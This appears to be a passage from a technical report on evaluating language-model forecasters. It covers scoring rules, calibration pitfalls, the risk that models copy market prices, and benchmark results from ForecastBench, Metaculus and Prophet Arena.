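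A more useful forecast can be worse calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question for each about whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1 percent and is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is elected. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 percent to each of the others. One of the five is elected, a rate of 20 percent where the forecast was 10, and none of the other 95 is. The second forecaster is worse calibrated but clearly more helpful to anyone wondering who will be pope. The Brier score, for which lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, with 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

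The problem is partly that one conclave is effectively a single event. Over many conclaves, the second forecaster's numbers might prove well calibrated. But even with unlimited data, someone who always states the overall frequency will be perfectly calibrated without separating events that happen from those that don't. A model that repeats a well-calibrated consensus will also pass every calibration test.

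### Averages over unequal questions

The lowest expected Brier score on a question depends on how predictable the event is, so a forecaster's average score reflects the choice of questions as well as skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions about events that are 50 percent likely and 50 about events that are 5 percent likely. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50 percent on all the other questions averages 0.125. Another who says 5 percent for every rare event but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the other questions averages about 0.099. A moderate improvement on the 50 percent questions therefore lowers the average more than perfect prediction of the rare events does.

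Scores from different sets of questions are even harder to compare. In the study by Li, Li and Cong, Claude Opus seemed to do better on recent questions than on those that resolved by the end of 2024, with a score of 0.193 against 0.207. But its separation was lower on the recent questions, at 0.034 against 0.048, and better calibration made up for most but not all of that loss. The total score improved because the recent questions were more predictable, with an uncertainty 0.018 lower.

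Gneiting and Raftery recommend comparing forecasters on the same cases. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Such ratios make scores easier to read, but they are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Murphy showed that when the ratio is based on the Brier score, the reward for misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

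The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores also affects which questions count most. Suppose a farmer covers the crop whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10 percent. Other people act at other thresholds, and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper score adds up the losses from bad decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold *q* a weight of 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), so a threshold of 1 percent counts about 25 times as much as one of 50 percent. This makes the logarithmic score more sensitive to mistakes in a nearly certain consensus. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting both scores, along with calibration.

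### Wrong outcomes

A score is valid only if the recorded outcome is correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites repeated mistaken or disputed resolutions on Polymarket and an error rate of 1 to 5 percent when an automated search system decided the outcomes of generated questions.

If a fraction *e* of all outcomes is recorded the wrong way round, an event with probability *p* will be recorded as a yes with probability:

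*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

When some outcomes are recorded wrongly, a proper score rewards forecasting what will be recorded instead of what will happen. If 3 percent of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who knows that an event has a 99 percent chance should forecast 96 percent. The logarithmic score is especially sensitive to these errors. With the same 3 percent error rate and true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, an otherwise perfect forecaster improves its expected logarithmic score by keeping every forecast between about 5.7 and 94.3 percent.

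Wrongly recorded outcomes are a particular problem when looking for errors in the consensus. Suppose the consensus is 98 percent confident on 1,000 questions and right on 980 of them. If 3 percent of outcomes were recorded wrongly, about 29 of those successes would look like failures, and about one of the 20 real failures would look like a success. About 60 percent of the consensus's apparent mistakes would then be recording errors, and a model that disagreed with the consensus at random would get undeserved credit for them. The opposite bias arises if whoever settles the questions relies on prevailing opinion, because the consensus and any model that copies it would be marked right when they were wrong. An evaluator should recheck the apparent failures, and a random sample of the apparent successes, against the original source.

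### Gambling for first place

With a proper score, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe, but a contest that rewards only the top scorer doesn't encourage this. Many questions depend on the same unknown event, as questions about American policy in 2025 depended on the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster who was unsure of the election result would allow for both possibilities on every question, but one who answered every question as if a particular candidate were certain to win could have a better chance of finishing first.

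*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* illustrates this with a long series of coin flips. A hidden fair toss decides whether the coin will land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third. One gambler always says two-thirds, another always says one-third, and the honest forecaster says one-half. Their expected Brier scores are:

| Forecaster | Coin favours heads | Coin favours tails | Average |
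|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Always says 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Says 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but, in a long enough series, almost never wins, because one of the forecasters who gambled will have guessed right. If many models enter a benchmark, the top model may rank first because it was overconfident in a guess that happened to be right. This can happen even if no model gambles deliberately, because models with different biases in effect make different bets.

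A contest can also reward disagreement for its own sake. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest reported considering how many competitors would make similar predictions, because a correct forecast that everyone shares does not improve an entrant's rank. The top of a ranking may therefore include lucky contrarians. Testing over several separate periods helps, provided both the forecast dates and the resolution dates differ, so that one election or epidemic does not affect every period.

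### Scoring by outcome and by agreement

All these faults concern how an evaluator compares forecasts with outcomes. An evaluator can instead compare forecasts with people's opinions. An organiser might pay forecasters for coming close to the median of an expert panel, or a developer might train a model on the approval of human raters.

The algebra of the Brier score shows what such a reward encourages. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the report *m* and the panel's median. If the forecaster is unsure what the median will be, the expected penalty is:

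(*m* − expected median)² + variance of the median

The best report is now the panel's expected median. The rule still works well for eliciting an honest forecast, but the forecast is of what the panel will say. The forecaster's own view of the event matters only if it helps predict the panel's answer.

If a developer combines the two kinds of reward and gives the outcome and the panel equal weight, the best report lies halfway between the forecaster's own probability and the expected median. The table shows the best report under each rule, assuming the forecaster has already taken into account what the panel's opinion reveals about the event.

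| Situation | Outcome only | Agreement only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster believes 70%, panel will say 90% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| New evidence, unknown to the panel, lowers the forecaster's belief to 40% | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Belief stays at 70%, but the panel will now say 60% for reasons unconnected with the facts | 70% | 60% | 65% |

Scoring a model's probabilities against outcomes rewards it for responding to new evidence and ignoring changes of opinion that no evidence supports. Scoring them by agreement with the consensus instead rewards consensus-tracking, which means following those changes of opinion and ignoring the evidence.

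Approval by raters works similarly when they judge an answer by whether it matches what they already believe. If 80 percent of raters think a claim is false, 80 percent will approve the answer "false", even if the evidence makes the claim 70 percent likely to be true. Raters who look up the facts are closer to scoring by outcome. Raters who read the model's argument with an open mind fall somewhere in between, because either a good argument or a merely persuasive one can change their view.

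Agreement with a panel is still useful, especially when the outcome is decades away. By the squared-gap result, a forecaster who matches the panel loses only the square of the panel's own error, which is at most 0.0025 if the panel is within five percentage points of the right probability. The loss is large only where the panel is badly wrong, but the forecasts of a model that has learned to match the panel cannot reveal those errors. Some methods, described in a later section, try to do better by rewarding answers that prove more common than people expected.

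Scoring by outcome does not guarantee independent reasoning either. A model trained on outcomes and shown the market price can get most of the available reward by learning to repeat the price. In the example of the 200 questions, repeating the consensus improved the score by 0.16 over always answering 50 percent, and the better-informed model's additional information improved it by another 0.0081.

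## Measuring what a model adds to the consensus

The central test of a model is whether its forecasts improve on the consensus that existed when it made them. Any improvement is likely to be small compared with what copying the consensus already achieves. Evaluators measure it in four ways: the edge, a leaderboard entry for a forecaster that copies the consensus, a regression that blends the model's forecasts with the consensus, and the gain in log-likelihood.

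### The edge

A model's *edge* on a question is the consensus's Brier score minus the model's. With *c* for the consensus, *m* for the model's forecast and *y* for the outcome (1 or 0):

edge = (*c* − *y*)² − (*m* − *y*)²

Suppose the market's probability is 60 percent and the model's is 70. If the event happens, the edge, which is the market's squared error minus the model's, is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. If it doesn't, the edge is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. When the right probability is 70 percent, the expected edge is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, the square of the ten-point gap. When the right probability is 60 percent, the expected edge is −0.01, and at 65 percent it is zero. The expected edge on a question is therefore positive if the right probability is closer to the model's forecast than to the consensus, and the edge is always zero if the model copies the consensus.

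The average edge shows whether a model did better or worse than the consensus, which a Brier score alone does not. But if all the models answer the same questions, ranking them by edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score:

average edge = consensus's average Brier score − model's average Brier score

Subtracting each model's score from the consensus's score cannot change the models' order, because the consensus's score is the same for every model. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirms this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The top entry by this difference was a version of GPT-4o that had the price in its prompt and scored 0.100. Fourteen of the top 15 entries had seen the price, so the ranking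 would be misleading as a measure of independent insight.

If forecasters answer different questions, ranking them by edge can give a different order from ranking them by plain score, because subtracting the market's score partly adjusts for difficulty. ForecastBench adjusts its market scores this way. Dominus cites a simulation by ForecastBench's organisers in which rankings by difficulty-adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with the true order of skill, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier scores.

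### The copier's line

ForecastBench publishes its results as an index. It adjusts each forecaster's average Brier score for difficulty and converts the result, *B*, as follows:

index = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one that always answers 50 percent scores 50. On 11 August 2026, Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the market price. The price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0769, which gives an index of 72.26. The price in the entrants' prompts was about ten days older and its Brier score was 0.0076 worse, which gives an index of 70.93, so a forecaster with that score was no more accurate than the price it was shown.

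The superforecaster median scored 75.6, and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below the lower line, and 239 did not reach the higher line, which nobody could reach by copying the price in the prompt.

The line has to be recalculated whenever questions resolve. The higher line was at 76.31 in April 2026 and fell four points over the next four months because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over the same period, although they had made no new forecasts and their edge had not changed. Comparing Cassi's August figure with the superforecasters' April figure would wrongly put Cassi almost four points behind, when it was one point ahead in August.

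### Blending the model with the consensus

A model can do worse than the consensus and still know something the consensus does not. To find out, an evaluator can mix the two forecasts and see which mixture would have scored best:

blend = *w* × model + (1 − *w*) × consensus

This is a regression of the outcomes on both forecasts, with weights that add up to one. The best weight has a simple formula:

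*w* = average of (*m* − *c*)(*y* − *c*) / average of (*m* − *c*)²

The numerator of *w* is positive if the model tends to depart from the consensus in the direction of the outcome. If its departures are unrelated to the outcomes, *w* is about zero. If the model always matches the consensus, *w* is undefined because there are no departures to measure.

Let *D* be the average squared gap between the model and the consensus, the denominator of that formula. Multiplying out the Brier scores then gives two results:

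edge = (2*w* − 1) × *D*

improvement of the best blend over the consensus = *w*² × *D*

The edge is positive only if the best blend gives the model more than half the weight, but the best blend beats the consensus whenever it gives the model any weight. Suppose a model's forecasts are typically 20 points from the price, so that *D* is 0.04, and the model's best weight is 0.3. Its edge is −0.016, so the model alone does worse than the price, but blending the two at that weight improves on the price by 0.0036.

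A more flexible regression replaces each probability *p* with its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and gives the price and the model separate coefficients that need not add up to one. It can therefore correct for forecasts that are consistently too cautious or too bold. But the coefficients are unstable when the model's forecasts are close to the price, because the regression can't separate the effects of two nearly identical numbers. Vaticinus Research split the questions of each round into random halves and ranked the entries by the model's coefficient in each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 when entries were ranked by Brier score.

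### The gain in log-likelihood

The fourth measure uses the same regression but ignores how it divides the credit. An evaluator calculates it in four steps:

1. Fit the outcomes using the log-odds of the price alone.
2. Fit them again using the log-odds of both the price and the model's forecast.
3. Subtract the average logarithmic score of the second fit from that of the first. The difference is the gain in log-likelihood per question, measured in units called nats.
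4. Subtract 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of questions.

The last step is necessary because adding any predictor, even random noise, improves the fit to the data used for fitting. In large samples the spurious gain averages 1/(2*N*), which is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50. Without the correction, a model tested on few questions would seem to contribute more than an equally good model tested on many.

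If the price is always 50 percent and a model gives the right probability, which differs from the price by *g*, the gain is about 2*g*² nats. A gain of 0.001 nats then corresponds to correcting each price by about two percentage points, and a gain of 0.09 nats to correcting each by about 21 points.

The measures can disagree, as the earlier example of 200 questions shows. The consensus gave every event a 90 percent chance, but half the events really had a 99 percent chance and the other half 81 percent. The random forecaster in the table also gives 99 or 81 percent, but without regard to which events are more likely. The gains in the table are those each forecaster would show in a very large sample.

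| Forecaster | Edge | Best weight in a blend | Log-likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Better-informed model (99 and 81 percent) | 0.0081 | 1 | 0.054 |
| Same information, too cautious (70 and 60 percent) | −0.0560 | 0.07 | 0.054 |
| Random departures (99 or 81 percent) | −0.0081 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious model has the worst edge in the table and gets almost no weight in a simple blend, but its log-likelihood gain is the same as the better-informed model's. The log-likelihood gain is therefore the best of the four measures for detecting information, but a poor guide to whether anyone should act on the forecasts as they stand. An evaluator should report it alongside the edge.

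### How many questions the test needs

The edge on a single question depends heavily on luck. In the example of 60 and 70 percent, the expected edge was 0.01, but the actual edge had to be either 0.07 or −0.13. To find the number of questions needed, suppose that the model is right, that the right probability is *p*, and that the consensus is off by a gap of *g*. The expected edge is then *g*². The edge changes by 2*g* depending on whether the event happens, so its standard deviation is 2*g*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Averaging over *N* independent questions divides this by √*N* to give the standard error. If the expected edge is to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, then:

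*N* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *g*²

| Right probability | Gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 256 | 1,024 | 6,400 |
| 95% | 76 | 304 | 1,900 |

These numbers are optimistic. An expected result of two standard errors gives the evaluator only an even chance of reaching that threshold, and an 80 percent chance takes about twice as many questions. Questions on which the model agrees with the consensus don't count towards the total, so a model that differs by ten points on one question in ten needs 4,000 questions to supply 400 useful ones. Questions that depend on the same events provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. The figures for 95 percent are also rough, because the result for 76 questions depends on about four unexpected outcomes.

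Good Judgment's comparison of 16 Senate races in November 2026 illustrates the problem. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, an edge of 0.015. Those scores were calculated as if the Democrat had won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130, and that one race would increase the edge by almost half, to 0.022.

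### ForecastBench entries against the market price

Dominus tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, by repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating the average edge. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5 percent, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

| Forecaster | Edge over the market | 95 percent interval | *p*-value before correction |
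|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system of May 2026 | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median, July 2024 | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

These two came closest to surviving the correction, but neither came near it. A single success among 527 tests would need a *p*-value below about 0.0001. But other people had named both in advance, so their uncorrected results are still reasonable evidence of a real advantage, though its size is very uncertain. The superforecasters' interval comes from only 57 questions, and its upper end is about 22 times its lower end.

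The count of 442 may be slightly too high. Dominus describes these entrants as having scored below the price they were shown, but the calculation used the price from the day forecasts were due. Over all the questions, copying the older price in the prompt exactly would have given an edge of about −0.0076, so some of the 442 may have equalled or beaten the price they saw. The leaderboard count of 204 out of 273 does not have this problem.

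Many entries' forecasts are close to the market price. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67 percent of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. Dominus points out that a system reading the same news as the traders would also end up near the price, so a close match does not show how it reached its forecasts.

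Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, searched 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026 for information that the price lacked. Most of the forecasts came from the organisers' standard runs, in which current models receive a few fixed prompts, some of which include the price or news articles. The average gain in log-likelihood was 0.0046 nats before correction for sample size and 0.0012 after it. As a check, Vaticinus fitted the regression on half of the questions from one round and tested it on the other half, which gave −0.001.

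Newer models did no better by this measure. Models released by mid-2024 added an average of 0.0014 nats, while those released in 2026 averaged −0.0024, which is effectively zero. This wasn't clear from the uncorrected figures because the recent rounds had only 40 to 100 resolved questions each, compared with about 250 in the early ones. The measure is too noisy to rank individual models, so a few may add something even though the average is near zero.

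Superforecasters' results show that the measure can detect a contribution. In the July 2024 round, 23 superforecasters added an average of 0.091 nats after correction, about 75 times the models' figure. Their advantage did not come from easier questions, since on the 56 questions they had answered, they added 0.084 nats and the models added −0.003.

The ratio of 75 is much less certain than the finding about the models. The interval for the difference on the 56 shared questions runs from 0.004 to 0.177. Each superforecaster answered only about 28 questions, too few to test the regression on questions held back, and the correction for sample size is least reliable when samples are small. The choice of market price may also matter. Vaticinus reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market on the 56 questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 on 57 from the same round, presumably because they used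 prices from different days. If Vaticinus used the older price, part of the superforecasters' gain came from more recent news. Dominus's analysis, which doesn't have this problem, still gives them an edge of 0.0173.

### Systems that do their own research

The clearest regression results come from Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, which searches for news and combines ten separate forecasts. Alur and colleagues blended its forecasts with the market price on two sets of questions. They scored the blend on each question using weights fitted to the other questions.

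| Question set | Market | System | Weight on system (95 percent interval) | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |
| 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |

On the heavily traded markets, the system did worse than the price, but the best blend still gave it a third of the weight, so its forecasts contained information that the price did not fully reflect. The formulas above reproduce the result. An edge of −0.015 and a weight of 0.33 imply that *D* is about 0.045, a typical gap of 21 percentage points between the system and the market. The best blend should then improve on the market's score by 0.33² × 0.045, or about 0.005, lowering it from 0.111 to 0.106.

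The weight of 0.87 on the ForecastBench questions is harder to interpret. The system's score of 0.075 matches its score when it was given the price, and without the price it scored 0.085. If the regression used forecasts made with the price, the price would get little extra weight because those forecasts already reflected it. The blend also did slightly worse than the system alone, which is not surprising when the weights are estimated from only 76 questions.

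Both results come from backtests, so leaked outcomes may have raised the weights. The 1,610 questions also come from only 322 markets, with five forecast dates each, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. Even so, the lower end of the interval on the larger set is well above zero. This result is the best evidence here that a language model system can add information to an actively traded price.

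*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a similar benefit on markets about whether a speaker will mention a particular word or phrase. Combining the market price with a model's forecast improved predictions, most of all when the price was in the middle of the range.

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark, measures a model's contribution by whether it could make money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to test models on 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025. Every model received the same news and market prices, so differences between them came from how they used the evidence, not how well they searched for it. The benchmark also scores a baseline that always submits the market's probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that many models had small calibration errors and promising returns, but took in new information more slowly than the market as events neared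 resolution.

Returns are more informative than calibration here, because a model that copies the consensus can be well calibrated but would never find a trade worth making. But a model can make money even with a negative edge. Suppose the price is 50 percent, the right probability is 55 percent and the model says 80. Its expected edge is 0.0025 − 0.0625 = −0.06, yet anyone who follows it and buys a contract for 50 cents will receive 55 cents on average. A positive return, like a positive weight in a blend, requires only that the model tend to differ from the consensus in the right direction.

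Traders can also skip every market where the price looks right, so their profits do not measure their systems' average edge. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes a start-up founder whose system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another whose system had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by wide margins. Profits on that scale are still hard to explain unless the systems' forecasts captured something that the prices did not reflect.

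### Where the consensus is easiest to improve

A model's contribution depends on how certain the consensus is. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared models with market prices and found them most competitive when the price was near 50 percent and least competitive when it was near 0 or 100. Dominus found the same pattern in 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench. The average forecaster's edge over the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain prices, twice the superforecasters' overall edge. The same model can therefore have very different edges on two benchmarks just because one has more questions with prices near 0 or 100 percent.

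This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a nearly settled price leaves little room for improvement. If the market price is 98 percent and that is the correct probability, a model that answers 90 percent to be safe will score worse by 0.0064 on average. A negative edge on such questions may therefore reflect only excessive caution. An evaluator can check this by recalibrating the model on earlier questions.

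The consensus of a profession can be as hard to beat as a market. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared language models' forecasts of companies' earnings per share with those of stock analysts, and the models did not consistently beat the analysts. On average, the models' forecasts fell at the 43rd percentile of the analysts' range, close to the middle, but only 41 percent of the individual forecasts were between the lowest and highest analysts' figures. An average near the consensus is therefore not a sign that the models are copying it. Prompting the models to anchor on the consensus raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range to 59.5 percent and made the forecasts less accurate.

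### Models that agree with people and with each other

Vaticinus Research cites a 2026 study by Jeddi, Segovia-Martín and Servan-Schreiber of the "accuracy–correlation effect", in which models' forecasts correlate more strongly with the human consensus as the models improve, and add less to a combination of human and machine forecasts. Models could be getting better at copying the consensus, but the same effect would also appear if they were getting better at weighing evidence, because two forecasters who both approach the right probabilities must also approach each other.

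The correlation between the size of a model's error on a question and the size of the market's is more informative. *TimeSeek* found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41. A model that copied the market price would have a correlation of 1, so these models were evidently not just repeating the price. Even two independent forecasters would have a positive correlation, because both make larger errors on unpredictable events. The models might still have drawn on opinion from other sources.

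When an evaluator chooses which model to add to a market or a crowd, a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one whose forecasts are redundant, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern among language models on Metaculus questions. Many leading models made such similar forecasts that adding another helped little, while Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like the others'. If ten similar models all show a small edge on the same questions, the evaluator has learned little more than one of them would have shown.

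### Parity with people and a small gain over the price

By the second half of 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference on ForecastBench between the superforecasters' median and systems from Cassi AI (*p* = 0.41), xAI (*p* = 0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (*p* = 0.14). Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions had passed the superforecasters on questions generated from data series.

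Metaculus's tournaments, which use a current group of professionals, show a similar result. In the summer 2026 results, which Wilson published on 1 December, the professionals led the bots narrowly, but the lead was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots did not catch up by copying them. Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

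These results are compatible with a small or undetectable gain over the market price, because even the superforecasters get most of their accuracy on market questions from information already in the price. On the 57 resolved questions that they answered in July 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, while always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Copying the market would therefore have achieved about 90 percent of the superforecasters' improvement over always answering 50 percent. A system can match the superforecasters by improving on the price by a similarly small amount, and a system that merely copies the price is only 0.017 behind them, a difference that is hard to detect with a few dozen questions.

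The parity results and the near-zero average also come from different systems and questions. The parity results concern a handful of the best research systems, whereas Vaticinus averaged over hundreds of standard model runs. ForecastBench's overall score gives equal weight to questions from data series, which have no market price to copy or beat and may suit models better than people.

A system can match a market by following it, as a test of forecasts about US interest rates shows. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve decisions, and the AI system did as well as the market. The system wrote in explaining one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market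 put it in the low 90s. Their greater confidence improved their Brier score by less than 0.01 relative to the market's, so an evaluator would need many such decisions to establish that the superforecasters were better.

### Separate results for models with and without search

A system can look skilled with search and unskilled without it, so averaging the two scores would misrepresent both versions. When Alur and colleagues turned search off on the 64 live markets mentioned earlier, their system's Brier score rose from 0.100 to 0.361, which is worse than always answering 50 percent.

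The kind of research a bot does also matters. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own, which used different models but the same prompt. None finished in the top ten, a first for the series, and only one finished in the top 20. The winning bot ran several research processes in parallel before it made a forecast. De Neufville, who works with the start-up Preseen, reports that its system came third in that season's Metaculus Cup, an open contest. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts Metaculus's own bot, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service, in 33rd place. In November, Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems.

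The ForecastBench data offer some evidence that research is what adds information to the price. Vaticinus found that the research systems submitted by outside teams added an average of 0.0040 nats, against 0.0012 for the standard runs. But the gain almost disappears when the best round is left out, and some of these systems search the live web, which exposes them to leakage. Vaticinus treats the idea as a hypothesis. The AIA Forecaster's weight of 0.33 is stronger evidence for it.

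An evaluator should report results with and without search separately, and compare each with the market price on the date of the forecast. If the system's forecasts are more accurate than that price over enough questions, and there is no leakage, the system added something the price did not reflect. If they are about equally accurate, the result is harder to interpret, because a system that reached the traders' conclusion by reading the news gets the same score as one that found their price and copied it.

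## Changing the evidence and the reported opinion separately

An evaluator can find out what influenced a model's forecast, which a score cannot show, by changing what the model reads. The evaluator asks the same question several times, each time in a new session, and varies the evidence and the reported opinion independently.

### The crossed experiment

Suppose the question is whether a new drug will meet its main target in a large trial. The evaluator writes two versions of the evidence, in which an earlier small trial had either good or poor results, and two versions of the reported opinion, in which a panel of specialists expects either success or failure. Combining them gives four prompts that are otherwise identical. The drug should be fictional, so that the model cannot have learned anything about it in training, and the evidence should not mention what anyone expects.

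The evaluator converts each stated probability to log-odds, the scale used earlier for blending forecasts. On this scale, evidence with a given likelihood ratio always adds the same amount, whatever the starting probability. This isn't true of percentage points, since moving from 50 to 60 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while moving from 95 to 99 percent takes 5.2. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100 percent, so the evaluator needs a rule for extreme answers, such as counting anything above 99 percent as 99.

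Two subtractions then give the results:

effect of evidence = average log-odds with good results − average log-odds with poor results

effect of opinion = average log-odds when the panel expects success − average log-odds when it expects failure

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The copier repeats the panel's forecast of 80 or 20 percent. The reasoner starts at even odds. It treats the small trial as favouring one side by 4 to 1, and the panel's view as favouring one side by 2 to 1.

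| Invented example | Copier | Reasoner who weighs both |
|---|---|---|
| Good results, panel expects success | 80% (log-odds 1.39) | 89% (2.08) |
| Good results, panel expects failure | 20% (−1.39) | 67% (0.69) |
| Poor results, panel expects success | 80% (1.39) | 33% (−0.69) |
| Poor results, panel expects failure | 20% (−1.39) | 11% (−2.08) |
| Effect of evidence | 0 | 2.77 |
| Effect of opinion | 2.77 | 1.39 |

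If the evaluator had used only the two prompts in which the evidence and the panel agree, the copier's forecast would have moved between 80 and 20 percent and the reasoner's between 89 and 11, so both would have seemed to respond to the trial. The evaluator can tell them apart using the two prompts in which the evidence and the panel disagree. Because both forecasters respond to opinion, the evaluator has to identify a copier by its lack of response to the evidence.

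A model's answers vary from run to run, so the evaluator needs to run each prompt several times and use many questions. The evaluator should also alternate the order of the evidence and the reported opinion, because many models give more weight to whatever comes last.

### Withholding and supplying the consensus

Most forecasting studies have used a simpler design, comparing forecasts the model makes with and without seeing the consensus. ForecastBench does this with its own baseline models, and Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Seeing the market price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points on the benchmark's 100-point index. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50 percent. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

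On the Brier scale, those three scores are about 0.235, 0.102 and 0.085. The models therefore got almost nine-tenths of the improvement that copying the market price would have given them, and their adjustments to the price made their forecasts less accurate on average. Excessive caution probably explains part of this loss of accuracy. In the Prophet Arena tests, Yang and colleagues found that most models given market prices stayed close to them but made less extreme forecasts, even when the prices were near 0% or 100%.

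In an early experiment of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, Schoenegger and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for forecasts, then showed them the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise (*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, 2024). The revisions improved accuracy by 17 to 28 percent. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, so the models benefited from seeing the crowd's forecast but did not combine it with their own especially well.

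These comparisons vary opinion alone. The tests of the AIA Forecaster mentioned earlier also varied the evidence, because Alur and colleagues ran the system with and without search as well as with and without the market price. All four Brier scores were:

| | Price withheld | Price supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the system did worse than the price it was shown, as ForecastBench's baseline models did. With search, it did better than the price, whether or not it was shown the price.

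In the table, search improved the score by 0.031 when the system lacked the price and by 0.028 when it had the price. Alur and colleagues conclude that access to the price greatly reduces the effect of search, because supplying the price achieved a good part of what searching did. The two gains support a weaker conclusion, since the second should have been much smaller if the price had already contained most of what the searches found. With only 76 questions and possible leakage, both gains are uncertain.

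*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a search system that also did better than the price it received, though not by a statistically significant margin. The system scored 83.8 on 200 ForecastBench market questions, while submitting the price would have scored 81.5.

### Why a forecast close to the price may not be a copy

In 2025 GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model on ForecastBench's market questions. Bastani and colleagues then found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Its forecast matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. They concluded that the model was copying the prices.

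That conclusion is reasonable for GPT-4.5, which had the price in its prompt and no access to news. Models without access to news do little better than chance when ForecastBench withholds the price, so GPT-4.5 had no plausible way to get within half a point of the market so often without using the price.

The same resemblance would be much weaker evidence about a system that does its own research, since the system could have reached the market's view by reading the same news as the traders. Many of ForecastBench's market questions are also nearly settled, so anyone who knows which way they are going will have a high correlation with the market. Dominus adds that outside teams do not publish their prompts, so a forecast that resembles the price on the due date could come from the older price in the question set or from a live price that the system looked up.

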